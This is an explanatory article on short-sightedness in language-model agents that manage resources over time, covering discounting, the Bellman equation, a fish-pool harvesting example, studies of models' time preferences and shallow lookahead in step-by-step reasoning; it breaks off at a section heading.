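# Short-sightedness in language-model agents that manage resources over time

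## What it means to be short-sighted when choices carry over

Short-sightedness, or myopia, means choosing based on the current period's result while giving too little or no weight to effects on later periods. A fishing company is short-sighted if it catches so much this year that few fish remain to breed. So is a shop that spends all its cash on this week's goods and cannot pay next month's rent. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have long studied such behaviour in people, animals and simple programs. It now matters for language-model agents too, because people have begun to give them tasks in which one choice limits the next, such as buying stock, spending a budget or running a firm.

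### Language-model agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It cannot manage anything over time on its own. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, points out that a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything it needs to know about last week has to be in the text it receives this week.

Developers get around this by running the model in a loop. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop on their own. If an agent runs a shop, for example, the surrounding software sends the model a text with the goal, the cash and stock at hand, a record of earlier weeks and a list of tools, which are actions the software can carry out. The model writes the next step, such as an order for 40 crates. The software places the order,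 adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". Scaffolding lets a model make plans, retain details and pursue a goal with much less human help.

An agent's record can't grow forever, because a model can take in only so much text at a time, and Anthropic reports that recall gets worse as the text gets longer. Many agents therefore write notes to a file and read them back later, or replace a long history with a summary. Both methods can lose details, which makes short-sightedness harder to diagnose. An agent that orders too much in week nine may have weighed the future badly, or it may no longer have the record of week eight's delivery.

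### When a choice carries over

Some repeated decisions need no foresight. *Illustrating the Suitability of Greedy and Dynamic Algorithms Using Economics's "Opportunity Cost"* (Callahan, Murphy and Elghafari, 2020) describes a factory manager who decides each period how much to produce at that period's price, with a total cost of 1,000 plus the square of the output. At a price of 100, the best output is 50 units, regardless of what the factory made before or will make next. As long as the plant is worth keeping open, the best choice for each period is also the best for all the periods together.

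The second case is a household that lives off its capital. It cannot invest what it consumes this year, so it starts next year with less. The manager in the first case bears the opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative forgone) at once, whereas the household bears it in later years.

The household faces a sequential resource decision, meaning a choice about money, stock, capacity or a natural resource that changes how much is available later. A choice is greedy when the manager picks the option that scores best on present information and ignores what another option would reveal or make possible. Such a choice can ruin the household, even though the manager loses nothing by it.

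*A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (Light, 2024) sets out a few terms needed to measure that damage and applies them to a retailer, among other examples.

- The **state** is the situation at the start of a period, here the number of units in stock.
- The **action** is what the agent does: how many units to have on sale, buying more if need be.
- The **reward** is the result of the period, here the takings minus the cost of new units and of storing unsold ones. Demand is random, and the unsold units are the next period's state.
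- The **horizon** is the number of periods over which results count.
- The **discount factor**, δ (Light writes β), is the weight on a reward one period later, relative to the same reward now. An agent with δ = 1 is fully patient, and one with δ = 0 ignores the future.

Each period of delay multiplies a reward's weight by δ, so at δ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives ten periods from now counts as about 35 today. With an endless horizon, δ has to stay below 1, since otherwise the sum of rewards could grow without limit.

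The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties these terms together:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + δ · E[V(s′)] }

V(s) is the value of being in state s, the most that an agent can expect to collect from there on. R(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a, s′ is the state that follows, and E is an average over chance. The best action is the one with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. The second term covers all later consequences. When the horizon is finite, one solves the equation backwards from the last period. Nothing follows that period, so its value is just the best immediate reward. One then uses that value to solve for the period before, and repeats this back to the start.

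When δ is 0, the second term vanishes, leaving one-step planning, which rates each action only by its immediate result. An agent that doesn't care about the future therefore makes the same choices as one that never works out future consequences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) note this equivalence in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, though they estimate discounting and one-step planning separately.

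One-step planning does not always look like greed. A retailer that plans this way counts the cost of storing an unsold unit but not the purchase that unit would save next week, so it orders too little.

### A pool of 100 units

The loss from planning only one step ahead is easy to compute for a natural resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which several agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons, and the simulation lasts 12 months. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The arithmetic is clearer with a single harvester and no collapse threshold.

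If the harvester takes all 100 units in the first round, nothing is left to double and the total is 100. A one-step planner would do this because no other action brings in more that round.

Taking 60 a round looks moderate but exhausts the stock in three rounds. The first harvest leaves 40, which double to 80. The second leaves 20, which double to 40, and the third takes those 40. The total is 60 + 60 + 40 = 160, and the remaining nine rounds yield nothing. Taking 10 units less each round could go on indefinitely. The extra 10 leave fewer fish to reproduce, so the shortfall doubles when the stock does.

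Taking 50 leaves 50, which grow back to 100. The harvester can do this for 11 rounds and then take all 100 in the twelfth, for a total of 550 + 100 = 650. Working backwards confirms that no plan does better. With one round to go, a full pool is worth 100. With two to go, it is worth 150 (50 now and 100 later), and each extra round adds 50. Leaving more than 50 gains nothing because the pool cannot exceed 100, and leaving less gives up growth.

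All this assumes full patience. With a discount factor below 1, consider one unit that the harvester could take now or leave. Taken now, it is worth 1. Left in the water, as long as there is room to grow, it becomes two units a round later, with a value today of 2δ. Leaving it pays when 2δ is above 1, so when δ is above one half. For a lone harvester, then, emptying the pool early is rational only if δ is below one half. The discounted totals of the three plans show the switch:

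| Harvest plan | δ = 1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 a round until the pool is empty | 160 | 146 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| 50 for 11 rounds, then 100 | 650 | 374 | 100 | 83 | 50 |

At exactly one half all three plans are worth the same, because each round of waiting doubles the fish and halves their weight. One half is a very low discount factor. It means that 100 units ten rounds from now count for about a tenth of a unit today. An agent that empties this pool in the first round, with nothing in its situation to justify such a discount, has made a mistake by almost any standard. (With several harvesters the sum changes, since what one leaves another may take.)

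The final harvest of 100 is an end-game effect, in which a harvester uses up a resource near a known last period. This is correct when nothing after that period counts. In round 12 the second term of the Bellman equation is zero however patient the harvester is, so one-step planning happens to give the right answer. Emptying the pool in round 11 instead would be a mistake, because the harvester would end with 600, 50 short of the best total. If the owner of the lake wants fish in it after the test, the calculation should include the value of those fish, and emptying the pool in round 12 may be wrong as well.

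How a test is scored therefore affects what its results mean. Piatti and colleagues set full efficiency at 12 × 50 = 600 units, which leaves out the extra 50 from the last round. A harvester that takes 50 every round reaches 600 without considering when the test ends. This fixed policy can serve as a rule baseline, a simple rule that researchers run in the same test to compare with the agent. An agent that collects 160 units here has done far worse than that rule.

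### When impatience is reasonable

Taking a reward early is short-sighted only if the agent should have given the future more weight. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) conclude that an agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and collect when the two rates become equal. They find the same rule behind problems in biology, economics and machine learning. In the pool, the fish grow at a rate of ln 2 (about 0.69) per round and the discount rate is −ln δ, so the growth rate exceeds the discount rate exactly when δ is above one half.

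The comparison also explains why a preference for the sooner reward is, by itself, weak evidence of impatience. Suppose a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each period, and an agent discounts it at a constant 5% per period. The reward's percentage growth slows as it gets larger, and the best time to collect it is period 20. Given a choice between periods 15 and 20, the agent should wait, because the reward grows by a third and waiting requires growth of at least 28%. Given a choice between periods 20 and 25, the agent should collect at period 20, even though its discount rate is the same, because the reward grows by only a quarter. Tannira and Bettencourt stress that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the reward is growing slowly or the agent is discounting steeply.

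They trace discounting to several causes and consider the most important to be the risk that the agent never collects the reward. The agent may die or fail, the reward may spoil, or someone may end the arrangement. In machine learning, one can read δ as the chance that the process continues for another round. A lone harvester who thinks each round is more likely than not to be the last should empty the pool now. If the chance of an early end is 5% a round, δ is 0.95 and the harvester should leave half the fish.

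A harvester may also have sound reason to discount future catches because money from fish sold now can earn interest. If the interest rate is i, the harvester should use δ = 1/(1 + i), which falls below one half only if i is above 100% a round. Few investments double that fast, but few fish stocks do either, and for a slow-growing species a lower interest rate can be enough to justify harvesting now. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, studied owners whose benefit is not proportional to the catch. For them, harvesting to extinction was optimal when the interest rate exceeded the species' growth potential, but only if the initial stock was small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that when a species needs some minimum number to survive, a sole owner with a small enough stock does best to harvest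 it to extinction at any discount rate. GovSim's floor of 5 tons is a minimum of this kind.

Uncertainty about the reward has a similar effect on anyone who dislikes risk. In the model that Tannira and Bettencourt use, risk lowers the effective growth rate from g to g − ησ²/2, where σ measures how much growth fluctuates and η how averse the agent is to risk. With average growth of 5%, fluctuations of 20% and η = 2, effective growth is only 1%, so even at a discount rate of 2% it is better to take the reward now. An owner who needs nearly all of today's income to avoid ruin can save almost nothing, and will look extremely impatient by standard measures of discount rates without actually being impatient.

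These reasons for discounting depend on the situation, and a tester can design a test without them. If a test runs for a stated number of rounds, never stops early and is scored on the plain total, its design sets the discount factor δ to 1. Hazard, interest and risk then can't justify accepting a smaller total in order to get more at the start.

### Impatience, shallow lookahead and settling too early

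An agent can go wrong about the future in three places in the Bellman equation, and people call all three errors "short-sighted."

Time preference is how much an agent favours sooner rewards over later ones when it understands both. An impatient agent favours sooner rewards more than its situation warrants, which means its discount factor, δ, is too low. For example, it knows that 50 fish left in the lake will become 100 by next month, but still takes them now.

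Shallow lookahead is a fault in how an agent estimates V(s′), the value of the next state. Lookahead means working out what an action leads to, one or more steps ahead, before choosing it. An agent without it might prefer 650 fish to 100 if someone showed it both totals, but it never computes them. Callahan and colleagues give a small network of routes in which the first steps are worth 2, 3 and 5. The step worth 5 leads to a total of 8, while the step worth 3 leads to a total of 13. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that such losses have no upper limit. It uses a choice between an action that scores well at once but leads nowhere and one that scores worse but opens the way to a reward of any size. A policy that picks the higher score at each step always misses the reward, and one step of lookahead is enough to find it. A long chain of written reasoning does not prove that an agent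 has looked ahead. In the one game that *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) covers, the models' reasoning looked like an expert's deep search, but flat, shallow evaluation drove their moves.

An agent that settles too early has defined the state s too narrowly. When payoffs are unknown, the state includes the agent's beliefs, and an action can be worth taking because it improves them. Tannira and Bettencourt treat such exploration as an investment, in which the agent gives up some reward now for information it can use in every later round. Suppose a shop's usual supplier brings a profit of 0.5 per order. A new supplier would bring 1 per order with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and one trial order reveals which. The trial order has an expected profit of 0.3, less than the certain 0.5 from the usual supplier. Over 12 orders, though, a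 shop that tries the new supplier and keeps the better one earns 7.45 on average, while a shop that stays with the usual supplier earns 6. The shop that stays also never learns whether the new supplier is better, because it has no record of orders from them.

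## Impatience: what models choose between money now and money later

Impatience is the easiest form of short-sightedness to test for, because the tester can state both the sooner and the later reward in the question, leaving the agent nothing to work out. Economists and psychologists have long asked people such questions, and researchers now ask language models too.

### From a choice to a discount rate

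The standard test is a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as $100 today or $110 in a year. The tester varies the amounts until the answer changes. At that point the respondent values the two rewards equally, and the difference between them is the extra money the respondent requires to wait.

One way to express the price is as an implied interest rate, the yearly rate at which the sooner amount would have to grow to match the later one. A model that switches at $105 for a one-year wait has an implied rate of about 5%. Psychologists more often use the hyperbolic formula:

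value = x / (1 + kd)

Here x is the reward, d is the delay in days and k is the discount rate, which is higher for more impatient people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports k = 0.0016 for several models and k = 0.013 for people without a drug dependence. At those rates, a payment 30 days away keeps about 95% of its value for the models and about 72% for the people.

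A constant discount factor δ reduces a payment's value by the same share for each period of delay, whereas under the hyperbolic formula that share shrinks as the delay grows. At k = 0.013, a payment loses 28% of its value over the first 30 days but only 7% between day 330 and day 360. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $120 in 30 days, because the later payment is worth only about $86 to them today. Offered $100 in 330 days or $120 in 360, the same person prefers to wait for the $120, but switches to the $100 when day 330 arrives. An agent with this pattern could make a sound plan to leave fish in a lake and then abandon it when the time came to harvest.

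### What models answered from 2024 to early 2026

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine models a "waiting game", in which a model chose between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller or equal sum now. They asked each version of the question 100 times and took the switching point to be the sum at which the model chose the immediate money half the time. Six models failed a competence test, which required a model to value money less as the delay grew and to prefer some money to none, so the analysis left them out. The other three all discounted the future more steeply than people do. The study's models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

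Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a model has a fixed level of patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, they measured how far a model's choices move between a prompt that favours the future and one that favours the present, a difference they call the Manipulability of Time Orientation. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, which reason in writing before they answer, chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but adjusted only partly to who the decision-maker was and where that person lived. The models that handled these instructions correctly also leaned towards the future when they decided as an AI rather than for someone else. A patience score therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and whoever writes an agent's instructions may be setting its discount factor without meaning to.

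A model's choices may also not fit any discount factor. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) varied the delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the sooner one, and fitted a surface that predicts how often a model waits. Normally a longer wait requires a larger premium. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, required a smaller one, as if someone asked for 20% extra to wait a month but only 10% to wait a year. No value of k or δ produces such answers. The model was reasoning in writing, which made choices more consistent in the rest of the study. The larger Qwen3-8B did require a larger premium for longer waits, though it hardly discounted short ones. An average score for Qwen3-4B would have hidden this pattern, but two models from one family are too few to show how common it is.

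*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 larger models, with more safeguards. Each model chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. The larger sum rose in small steps, such as from $100.10 to $105 for the one-month wait. The researchers asked every question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the repeats. They then calculated the interest rate that best fitted the choices and a reliability score that measured how closely the choices followed any single rate.

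They also ran a competence check, in which the prompt stated an interest rate to apply, from 1% to 20%, and offered sums just above and below the break-even point. The 15 models that took it were right 94% to 100% of the time, so poor arithmetic can't explain much of what the models chose when the prompt stated no rate. Giving the user any of 36 different names barely changed the rates implied by the models' choices, though this was the only kind of wording change tested.

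The implied annual interest rates for six of the models, oldest first within each company, were as follows:

| Model | All delays | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
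| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Newer models were mostly more patient and more consistent. GPT-5 had a reliability score of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was an exception, since it was newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but required about twice as much interest to choose the later payment.

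Its rates also fall as the delay grows, as they do in hyperbolic discounting, but a single hyperbola fits them badly. The k that gives 25% for one month predicts 22% for a year and 16% for five years, while the measured rates are 12% and 9%. A flat charge for waiting fits better. If the model applied 9% a year and also wanted about $1.30 for having to wait at all, the implied rates for the four delays would be 24%, 11%, 10% and 9%. Fish and colleagues suggest a cost of this kind, and the model's written reasons support it. In one of 20 trials it took $100 now over $105 in a month, and one reason it gave was that $5 did not cover the trouble of keeping track of the payment.

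A model whose choices imply a discount rate near 5% may be applying a market interest rate rather than showing a preference for money sooner. Ross and colleagues point out that the right discount on money depends on interest rates. A user who can earn 5% on savings should take $100 now over $104 in a year, however patient that user is, because the $100 will grow to $105.

### One model with two scores

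Psychologists developed the Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ-27) to compare people with and without a heroin addiction. It consists of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and the answers give a discount rate, k, which is higher for less patient people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which they told to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job. They also report scores for a Claude and a Gemini model. k was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the other three, compared with 0.013 for the human control group. When the prompt described a long-term heroin user instead, k rose to 0.0041 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0025 for Qwen3-8B, while real heroin patients score about 0.025. By this measure, all four models were far more patient than the human controls, and the two Qwen models remained so when answering as a heroin user.

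The scale is coarse, however, because the scoring method picks k from a short list of values, each midway between those of two neighbouring questions, according to which agrees with the most answers. This may be why three different models tied at exactly 0.0016. Over 30 days, that value implies an interest rate of about 57% a year, whereas the Claude models' choices in *EconEvals* implied 6% to 12% a year for a one-month wait. The two studies probably used different versions of Claude, but that alone is unlikely to explain a five- to tenfold gap.

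A finer test of the Qwen models gave very different results. For each of the 27 questions, the researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the exact later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, at which the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018 and a mean of 0.076. These switching points make it less patient than people, although the usual scoring makes it about five times as patient.

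With written reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B had a switching point on only 10 questions, because on many of the others it took the immediate money whatever the alternative. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. When the later amount was $85, it cited inflation as a reason not to wait, which makes no sense for a seven-day delay. In the role of the heroin user, it chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days but switched at $925, even though it gave nearly the same argument for immediate money both times. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 now. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models have no stable underlying preference, and they limit that conclusion to this family of small models.

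A separate test measured whether 30 models, including much larger ones, take a deadline into account. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline by which the choice should bring the greatest benefit. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the six-month payment would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, still picked the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice depended almost entirely on which option came first in the prompt. Leading models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time.

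The researchers attribute the Claude models' success to a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short option", rather than to reasoning. This objection is weak because the long payment arrives at ten years, so a perfect reasoner would switch at the same point. Their evidence from prompts without a horizon is stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it came second in the prompt and 17% when it came first, so its average of 55% mostly reflects the order of the options rather than a moderate preference for waiting.

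The deadline test checks whether an agent that manages resources waits for rewards that will come after the horizon has ended. This mistake is as harmful as taking a reward too early, but an agent that makes it regularly could still score as very patient on a questionnaire.

### How one model represents time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to see where its choice comes from. The model passes text through 36 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the preference for sooner or later from the activations. They also copied activations from one run into another to see which of them changed the choice. In one pair of prompts, the only difference was a sentence setting an eight-month horizon. The model chose $20,000 in six months with the sentence and $500,000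 in ten years without it.

Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, and especially to attention in layer 24. Attention carries information from one part of the text to another. Activations in these layers order time horizons from seconds to centuries. At the end of the user's message, this ordering is clear, but the activations for "sooner" and "later" choices still overlap. Over the next few markers, which open the model's reply, attention turns the graded information about time into a clean split between the two options. The model therefore represents a two-year horizon differently from a five-year one, but little of that difference carries over to its answer. This fits the deadline test, where the model chose by position at both horizons.

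The preference was easiest to read in layer 26, where a probe was right 99% of the time, but easiest to change in layers 19 to 22. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but making the pattern stronger damaged the text. The same region also holds unrelated information, such as whether an earlier step in a calculation went wrong, so it is not dedicated to patience. These results come from one small model, and the researchers describe their evidence for steering the preference as suggestive.

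### Financial advice over a simulated lifetime

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests what would happen to people who followed a model's advice on saving and spending every year of their adult lives. This is much closer to a sequential resource decision than questionnaires about isolated sums of money.

They first asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to an AI adviser about their situation, spending and investments. They then simulated 1,000 people who start at age 22 with no wealth, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each simulated year, the software picked a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures with those of the simulated person. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a second model turned the answer into amounts to spend and save. The simulation then drew pay, job losses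 and investment returns at random, and the results carried over to the next year. GPT-5.2 had no record of its earlier advice, so past years affected its answers only through the figures in the new message.

In one example, a 26-year-old had an after-tax income of $62,223 and $24,380 in savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses and automatic investment of 15% to 25% of gross pay, with the rest free to spend. The second model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving.

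To measure the patience in such advice, Choukhmane and colleagues asked what discount factor would lead a perfectly rational planner to build up the same wealth during working life and hold a similar share of it in equities. This discount factor, δ (β in their notation), was 1.034 for GPT-5.2, 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.032 for the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra. A value above 1 means that later spending counts for more than spending today. At 1.034, the benefit of spending 30 years from now has about 2.7 times the weight of the same benefit today. Few people would call such a value reasonable, though it causes no mathematical trouble here because life in the simulation ends by age 90.

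The researchers offer two possible explanations. The advice might allow for money that people want to leave to their heirs, though respondents rarely mentioned this. Or the target might be deliberately high because people usually save less than an adviser recommends. The advice would also improve on what many people do now. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had under $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30.

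The same advice was poor in bad years. When a simulated person lost a job, income and recommended spending both fell by about half. The rational planner in the researchers' model barely cuts spending in such years, because it has saved for them.

A simple rule can produce both of these results, even though they look contradictory. Suppose an adviser always recommends saving 20% of income. A household that follows this advice and takes home $60,000 a year spends $48,000 and saves $12,000, so after eight years it has $96,000, assuming no investment return. Then a job loss cuts its income to $30,000. Under the rule, it now spends $24,000 and saves $6,000, although it could have kept spending $48,000 for more than five years by drawing on its savings. The household's estimated discount factor is high because it saves every year and its wealth keeps growing, but its spending each year depends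 only on that year's income.

GPT-5.2's advice relied on rules of this sort. Of the saving rates it recommended, 31% were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were 4% of wealth or less, in line with a rule that many human advisers use. That rule is far too cautious for someone near the end of the simulation, and it left retirees with money they should have spent. Similarly, the investment advice mostly dealt with where to put new savings and seldom suggested changing existing investments.

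A discount factor can't describe this fault. In the textbook case without risk, the best plan sets each year's spending by the formula

next year's spending / this year's spending = (δ(1 + i))^(1/γ)

where i is the return on savings and γ measures how much the household dislikes uneven spending. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated γ at 5.3. With δ at 1.034 and an assumed return of 2%, spending should rise by about 1% a year. Income does not appear in the formula at all, so as long as the household has savings to draw on, no value of δ makes spending follow income up and down. Nor is the cut after a job loss a sign of impatience, since an impatient household would run down its savings. The advice is short-sighted in another way, because it treats this year's income as a guide to what the household can afford over many years.

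Missing information explains little of this. Spending fell almost as much after a job loss when each message included all the figures and asked for amounts directly. A more structured prompt gave the assumptions about returns and taxes and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. With that prompt, spending fell less and recovered faster, and δ dropped to 0.990.

### Does a patient answer predict patient conduct?

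A patience score can rule out impatience as an explanation for bad conduct. In the lake from the previous section, where the fish double every month, a lone harvester has reason to take all the fish at once only if its monthly δ is below one half. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the least patient model in *EconEvals* at one month, has a monthly δ of about 0.98. The human control group's k gives a δ of 0.72 for the first month, and even the heroin patients' k gives 0.57. If a model tested in *EconEvals* empties the lake in the first round, the impatience it shows on questions about money is too small to be the cause.

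That argument is weaker for slower-growing resources. If a forest gains 8% in value a year, an owner with an implied rate of 5% should let it grow, while one with a rate of 11% should cut it now. The differences among the models in the table would therefore determine whether they cut or wait, if their rates for cash also apply to timber. Fish and colleagues leave open how far their rates hold in other contexts, and the direct comparison, covered in a later section, found that elicited preferences do not reliably predict play in resource games.

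There is good reason to expect such a gap, because the question "$100 now or $105 in a month?" includes both outcomes, whereas an agent harvesting a resource has to calculate the totals itself. A model can therefore give perfectly patient answers and still fail to work out those totals.

The model also makes each choice on the questionnaire only once. In a delay-of-gratification test, a child sits in front of a sweet and gets a second one only by leaving the first alone until the experimenter returns. The waiting game that Ross and colleagues used comes closest to this among the tests here, but the model in it makes a single choice and never has to hold out. An agent that manages a resource has to decide to wait again in every round, often with only its notes to remind it why. Suppose it chooses correctly 95% of the time, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did when the offer was $105 in a month, and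 that its lapses are independent. It would then get through 12 rounds without a lapse only 54% of the time. A lapse can also do more damage than it would on a questionnaire, because one impatient harvest can be enough to empty the lake, while one impatient answer in 20 hardly changes the score.

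## Shallow lookahead: rating an action only by its next result

In the lake example from the first section, even a perfectly patient agent can take all the fish at once because it never works out how many it could catch over the year. This is shallow lookahead, and one-step planning is its extreme form.

An impatient agent may take the same catch as one with shallow lookahead, so a tester can't identify the fault from the catch alone. One way to tell them apart is to point out the later consequence to the agent and change nothing else. An agent that had not worked out the consequence should then change its choice, while an impatient agent should choose as before because it had already taken the consequence into account.

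Zhang (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Seen Is Set in Stone*. The agent reads records and can then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record makes it impossible to change the fact it needs to change. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the much older GPT-4o-mini read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. The first three models played optimally when reading had no such effect. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of their mistakes, and the same reminder on every record removed most of them. The reminder did not make success more valuable, so these models had made mistakes because they failed to work out what reading would do, not because they gave success too little weight. Nothing Zhang tried helped GPT-4o-mini, which may not have been able to work this out at all.

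### The case that reasoning is greedy

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* argues that shallow lookahead is built into step-by-step reasoning. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model that reasons step by step gives each available action a score for how good it looks now, and takes the action with the best score.
2. An agent that chooses this way can do arbitrarily badly, because the score need not reflect anything that happens later.
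3. Keeping several candidate plans instead of one does not cure this.
4. Working out even one further step can cure it.

The researchers conclude that better reasoning will not turn into planning, and that an agent needs to search explicitly through possible futures. They prove their claims about what such agents can and can't achieve, but they assume that models choose by a local score.

The first proof uses only two actions. Suppose a shop has a broken cold store and one free day. The owner's agent can paint the shop front, which it scores at 7, or repair the cold store, which it scores at 4. Neither job brings in money that day.

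```
Free day
├── paint the front (score 7):  0 today, 0 tomorrow     total 0
└── repair the store (score 4): 0 today, 100 tomorrow   total 100
```

The agent paints and earns nothing. If repairing would bring in a million tomorrow instead of 100, the agent's scores would be the same, so it would still paint and would miss out on the million. The same kind of example can be built for any agent whose scores favour one action over another.

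Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial plans and extends them all, only partly solves this problem. A beam of two would keep both branches of this tree. But if the shop has nine useless jobs that each score 7, a beam of eight fills up with them and drops the repair at the first step, before the repair has brought in any money. A wider beam takes more useless jobs to fill, but enough of them will fill a beam of any fixed width.

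Lookahead solves the same problem by ignoring the scores. The agent simulates each job, using correct knowledge of what follows, and adds up the money: 0 + 0 for painting and 0 + 100 for the repair. The researchers call this a lookahead of depth 1, which is confusing because their appendix defines depth as the number of rewards the agent adds up, and the proof needs two, today's and tomorrow's. An agent that counted only today's reward would get zero for both jobs, fall back on the scores and paint.

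Two rewards are not enough when the payoff takes longer to arrive. For an agent that adds up k rewards, in a task of H steps with no reward larger than R, the appendix proves that there are tasks in which

loss ≥ R · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Over 12 steps with rewards of up to 100, an agent that counts two rewards can lose at least 300, and one that counts five can still lose at least 100.

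These are worst cases, and many tasks need much less. In the lake, a harvester that counts only this month's catch and next month's finds it best to take 50 now and 100 next month. If it recalculates every month, it takes 50 until the last month and then 100, which gives the full 650. An agent that looks two months ahead therefore gets the same total as one that looks 12 months ahead. Their results could differ with an orchard that first bears fruit in its fifth year, because an agent that looks two years ahead would never plant it.

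### Question answering as a walk through a graph

To test the argument, the researchers used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. For example, a film is linked to its director, and the director to a place of birth, so an agent can find where the director was born by starting at the film and following two links. If it first follows the link to the leading actor instead, it may never reach the answer.

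The questions came from three existing sets. Those in WebQSP need one or two links, those in ComplexWebQuestions typically two to four, and GrailQA has more complex combinations. For each question, the agent received a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. The default model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small open model from 2024. The researchers kept the model and the scoring the same and varied only the rule for choosing a link:

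- **Single step** takes the link with the best immediate score.
- **Beam search** keeps the eight partial paths with the best total score so far.
- **Lookahead** follows each link for two steps and takes the one with the best total.

Across four models and two agent frameworks, agents answered 59.8% of ComplexWebQuestions correctly with the single-step rule, 63.3% with beam search and 66.5% with lookahead. As questions required more links, accuracy fell quickly with the first two rules and more slowly with lookahead.

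The researchers also identified "myopic traps" among the possible first links. They scored every first link in advance and used the full graph to check where it led. A link was a trap if it was among the best-scoring ones but cut the agent off from the answer or made the route much longer than another link would have. Every question also had at least one safe first link. The averages over the three question sets were:

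| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

Beam search took traps more often than single step because it adds up the same misleading scores. FLARE, a fuller search method from the same paper that a later section covers, took traps 17.8% of the time and recovered from 29.7% of first errors. All the rules did equally well when the researchers forced the first link to be correct, and all of them failed when it was forced to be a trap, so most of the damage in this setting came from the first choice.

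In WebQSP, the single-step method took a trap 51.8% of the time, but its accuracy with the default model was 74% or 80%, depending on the framework. If every trap led to failure, its accuracy could be at most about 48%. Either the trap rates come from a selection of questions, or many of the traps that agents took on their own only made the route longer.

The experiment also does not test the assumption about reasoning, because the researchers programmed the single-step rule to take the best-scoring link. A trap is by definition a link with a good score and a bad outcome, so the 55.6% measures how often local scores are misleading in these graphs, not how often a model would choose a trap if it could think about the route first.

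### Whether reasoning models really choose this way

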